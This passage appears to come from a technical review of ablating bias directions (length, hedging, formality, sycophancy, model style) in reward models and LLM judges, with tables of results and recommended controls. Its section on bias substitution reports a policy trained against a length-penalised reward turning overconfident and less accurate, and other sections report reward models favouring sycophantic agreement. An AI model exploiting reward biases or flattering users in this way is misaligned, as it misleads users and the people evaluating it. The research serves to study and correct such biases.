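The guarantee still doesn't ensure that the cue is gone. A nonlinear classifier may detect what remains, and so may the judge's later layers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't even force a linear probe's AUROC to 0.5. If formal answers score −1, −1 and 2 and informal ones all score 0, both groups average 0, but a formal answer outranks an informal one only a third of the time, so the AUROC is 1/3.

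Formal and informal answers can also have the same mean activation overall but differ within groups. Suppose formality raises one entry of the activation by 1 in good answers and lowers it by 1 in bad ones. If good and bad answers are equally common, the overall means match and LEACE removes nothing. A probe fitted to the good answers alone would still detect formality. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each level of the task. The second kind matters for judges that compare answers of similar quality.

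### Ablating a mixed direction

These methods remove whatever direction the probe learned from its labels, so a confound in the labels carries over to the ablation. In the earlier example of a formality probe trained mostly on templated formal answers, the probe's direction had a cosine of 0.38 with formality and 0.92 with templating. Ablation removes a share of each component equal to the squared cosine, or about 15% of the formality component and 85% of the templating component. Because the subtracted vector points partly along both features, the amount of each feature in the original activation also affects the other feature's component after ablation.

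The table gives the effects on two imaginary judges, one whose score depends only on formality and one whose score depends only on templating.

| Judge's score depends on | Formality effect before | Formality effect after | Template effect before | Template effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | −1.07 |
| Templating | 0 | −0.36 | 3 | 0.44 |

The first judge keeps most of its preference for formality but starts penalizing templates. The second loses most of its preference for templates. A researcher who believes the direction represents formality would wrongly conclude that the second judge had relied on formality.

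The mistake would not show up in the original data, where the gap between the average scores of formal and informal answers is the formality effect plus 0.8 times the template effect. Ablation makes the class means equal, so this gap falls from 1 to 0 for the first judge and from 2.4 to 0 for the second. Ablation therefore appears to work perfectly on both judges, and the difference is visible only in separate results for the four cells of a crossed design.

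### Length and hedging in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ablated difference-of-means directions in five reward models. Four are recent and built on Llama or Qwen, and the fifth is older and built on the encoder DeBERTa. They used the last token's activation at the final layer, just before the model computes the reward.

Their length pairs each contained two correct solutions to the same school maths problem. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a concise solution, averaging 171 words, and then expanded it to an average of 477. In each hedging pair, one response stated "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

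The test for length bias had each reward model choose between a correct solution and an incorrect one of about 184 words. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
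| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model scored 83.7% mainly because it preferred long solutions, and without the length direction it did no better than chance. The recent models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Ablation recovered most of this loss in three of them with little effect on results for concise solutions, but it barely helped Skywork-Llama-8B. The direction may represent more than length, because the instructions for the long solutions also asked for more explanation and context.

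Before ablation, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After ablation of the hedging direction, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point loss to a 3.6-point gain. The reward models' remaining preferences were also more sensible. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always preferred the direct wording, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After ablation, it preferred the direct wording 65% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time when it did not.

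Full ablation was not always best. Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well each model's preferred label correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Subtracting only half of each component kept Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35. The confidence directions in that model apparently carried useful information as well as bias.

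#### Transfer to other answers

On RewardBench 2, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length ablation and did not change after the hedging ablation. Fein and colleagues report that accuracy was not significantly worse by more than 5 points, which is a generous margin. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points after the length ablation.

The length direction came only from maths solutions, yet removing it reduced the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. This is good evidence that the direction generalises. Removing it didn't make the model a better judge, though, as accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Mukherjee and Sitaram's length ablation likewise removed a preference without improving agreement with people.

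In the recent models the correlation rose instead, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. The formula for r′ explains how the same method can have opposite effects, since these models' rewards fell along the length direction. Fein and colleagues see the rise as correcting the bias against long solutions. But on RewardBench 2 the models already gave longer answers higher rewards, so a further rise is a correction only if those answers deserve even higher rewards.

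All the hedging pairs used the same stock opening, so the hedging direction might have represented only that opening's wording. To check, Fein and colleagues took 257 cases in which the ablation changed the preferred answer on RewardBench 2 and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty expressed in each answer from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the direction responds to hedging more generally.

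In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem. Ablation reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a problem from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, while accuracy for the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. A similar test on open-ended prompts used new length directions fitted to other prompts from the same collection, so it provides little evidence about transfer from maths.

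### Why sycophancy and model style resisted

A user who writes "I think the answer is" followed by a suggestion can sway a reward model towards that answer. Fein and colleagues built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with such suggestions. On the BigBench questions, removing this direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced agreement with right ones from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, removing the direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced agreement with right ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

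The problem is probably that agreement is sometimes correct. A direction that represents agreement contributes to both good and bad verdicts, so a perfect ablation would remove its contribution to both.

They also found that rewards depend on which language model a text resembles. They measured the probability each of ten models assigned to a text, compared with the median for the other nine. The rank correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 for one pair of models. They argue that removing a single direction can't eliminate this preference, because the preference is entangled with content and its sources vary from prompt to prompt.

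Iterative projection gave them a second test. They fitted a classifier to each property, removed its direction and fitted another. These are the ranges of AUROC over the five reward models:

| Property | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a wrong or a right suggestion | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

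Fein and colleagues take this as support for dividing biases into simple ones, which a single direction captures, and complex ones. Hedging fits that division well. Model style does not, because removing one direction left little of it, about as little as for length. Model style is harder to detect before ablation, but it doesn't seem to be spread over many directions. Ablating the length direction in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B recovered most of that model's lost accuracy, but length was still detectable at 0.77.

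The most useful results are for agreement, where most of the reward models hardly distinguished agreeing with a wrong suggestion from agreeing with a right one. This helps explain why the ablation reduced both. Redundant information should leave the second classifier above chance, which conflicts with Fein and colleagues' reading of values below 0.5 as a sign that the information has several pathways.

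### What a refitted probe recovers

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether ablation removes what the probe detected. The main experiments used small four-layer models trained on tasks with exact answers, such as determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones so far, or how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. Jiang fitted a logistic regression probe for the answer, ablated its direction and fitted a new probe to the altered activations.

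After one direction was removed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of 60 runs. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after removal. For Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention, accuracy on the bit task was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

The transformer still lost almost a third of its accuracy on brackets after the ablation, whereas no model lost more than 5% on the bit task. The information was still there in both cases, so neither result tests whether the model needed it. The usual interpretation would be that the transformer needed the information for brackets and that no model needed it for the bit task.

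Jiang explains this with an activation that contains the same label y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first entry, ablation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second. Ablation will therefore make a model fail if it uses the first entry but won't affect a model that uses the second, even though a probe can recover the label equally well from either model.

Jiang's result applies most directly to logistic regression. In this example, the difference of class means points along (1, 1), and removing that direction would leave nothing for a probe to detect. A difference-of-means ablation makes the class means equal on its own training data, so it will usually pass the refitting check there, and the check is informative for this ablation only on other texts.

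Jiang then used iterative projection to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the bit task and a task about combining permutations, nine of ten models lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random dimensions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%. The information therefore appeared essential, although it had seemed unimportant when Jiang removed only one direction.

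The bracket task shows why the comparison with random dimensions is necessary. Removing 100 selected dimensions reduced the transformer's accuracy above chance by 93%, but removing 100 random dimensions reduced it by 59%. The contrast was clearer at 32 dimensions, where the reductions were 83% and 4%.

Even this procedure isn't a complete test of whether a model needs the information. In one run on the bit task, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51% after Jiang removed 23 directions, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The model may have used the information in a nonlinear form. In larger pretrained models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang reached the limit of 256 directions. The removed directions can also contain other information that a model needs. None of these models was a judge, and a judge can reach a good verdict without using information about formality,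 whereas a model has to track the bits to solve the bit task.

### Correcting one cue can strengthen another

When a reward model is used to train another model, removing one bias may lead the trained model to exploit a different one. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a length penalty rather than an ablation. The result is still relevant because ablation before a linear reward also subtracts a multiple of a cue score.

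The study trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for every token. With the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and multiple-choice accuracy did not change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

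The proposed explanation is that hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages hedging, and reward models already score confident answers higher. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the changes, but not that this explanation is correct. Short answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could by itself lower accuracy.

The paper proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. Its proof constructs four cases that have identical benchmark results and differ only in the model at the start of training. The correction succeeds in one case and overshoots in another. In the other two, it moves the problem to another feature, though one of these still shows a net gain. The paper also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported in enough detail to tell these outcomes apart.

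It therefore recommends using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. This check matters less for a judge that only scores finished answers, because no model is learning to raise its scores.

### Do probing, transfer and intervention agree?

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) applied three tests to each of seven biases in five model families. The biases come from hints in the prompt that can sway an answer, not from features of style. The tests check whether a probe can detect the bias, whether the probe transfers to a dataset left out of training, and whether intervening on the direction changes the model's behaviour.

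According to the study, the three tests agree. Each bias had a direction that passed all three, and these directions overlapped to different degrees in different models but remained distinct. Agreement among three tests is stronger evidence than a single test, but a direction that tracks a confound present in every dataset could also pass all three.

In Jiang's experiments, probing and ablation identified different layers as most important. In Pythia-160M, a small language model that Jiang fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but ablation did the most damage at layer 7, where it caused a 30-point drop. Choosing the ablation layer by probe accuracy would have understated the effect.

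The study of seven biases also concludes that alignment tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, largely shapes these directions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) complicates this conclusion with its finding that the attention heads that make models abandon a correct answer after a hint already exist before alignment. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the aligned model hardly changed how often it abandoned a correct answer.

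The prompt format can distort comparisons between pretrained and aligned models. Most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so few of their answers can change from correct to incorrect. Alignment seemed to increase the bias in four models when both versions used chat format, but in plain text the increase disappeared or reversed in three of them.

In three models, resetting eight attention heads reversed 69–92% of the answers that hints had changed, across four kinds of hint, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Each bias could still have its own direction, since the same heads can carry different information. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, and the heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

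### Controls for an ablation

The effect of ablating a formality direction in a judge should be compared with the effect of ablating random directions that remove as much variance. An unmatched random direction typically accounts for about 1/4,096 of the squared length of a 4,096-entry activation, so removing it changes almost nothing. Jiang therefore also used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. If the ablation removes several dimensions, the random comparison should remove the same number.

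Several random draws are necessary because a single draw may include something important by chance. When Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between two versions of a model, some random sets of layers had as large an effect as the layers they were testing. Those random sets included a layer with one of the heads that mattered, and new random sets without that layer had little effect.

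The next comparison is with the direction for another cue, such as length, because the two directions may share a component, as they did in Xu and colleagues' steering experiments.

Refitting the probe after ablation tests whether formality is still readable. This should be done on crossed texts. In the mixed-direction example, a new linear probe fitted to the original mix would do no better than a constant guess, even though formality would still move the activation on crossed texts by 92% of its original distance, which a new probe could detect. A second probe, for templating, would show how much of the confound the ablation had removed.

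Finally, the judge's accuracy should be measured on answers of known quality, separately for answers with and without the cue. A drop may mean that the direction also carried information about quality. The acceptable drop should be small and fixed in advance. If it is 5 percentage points, an ablation could pass even after making about one in twenty correct verdicts wrong.
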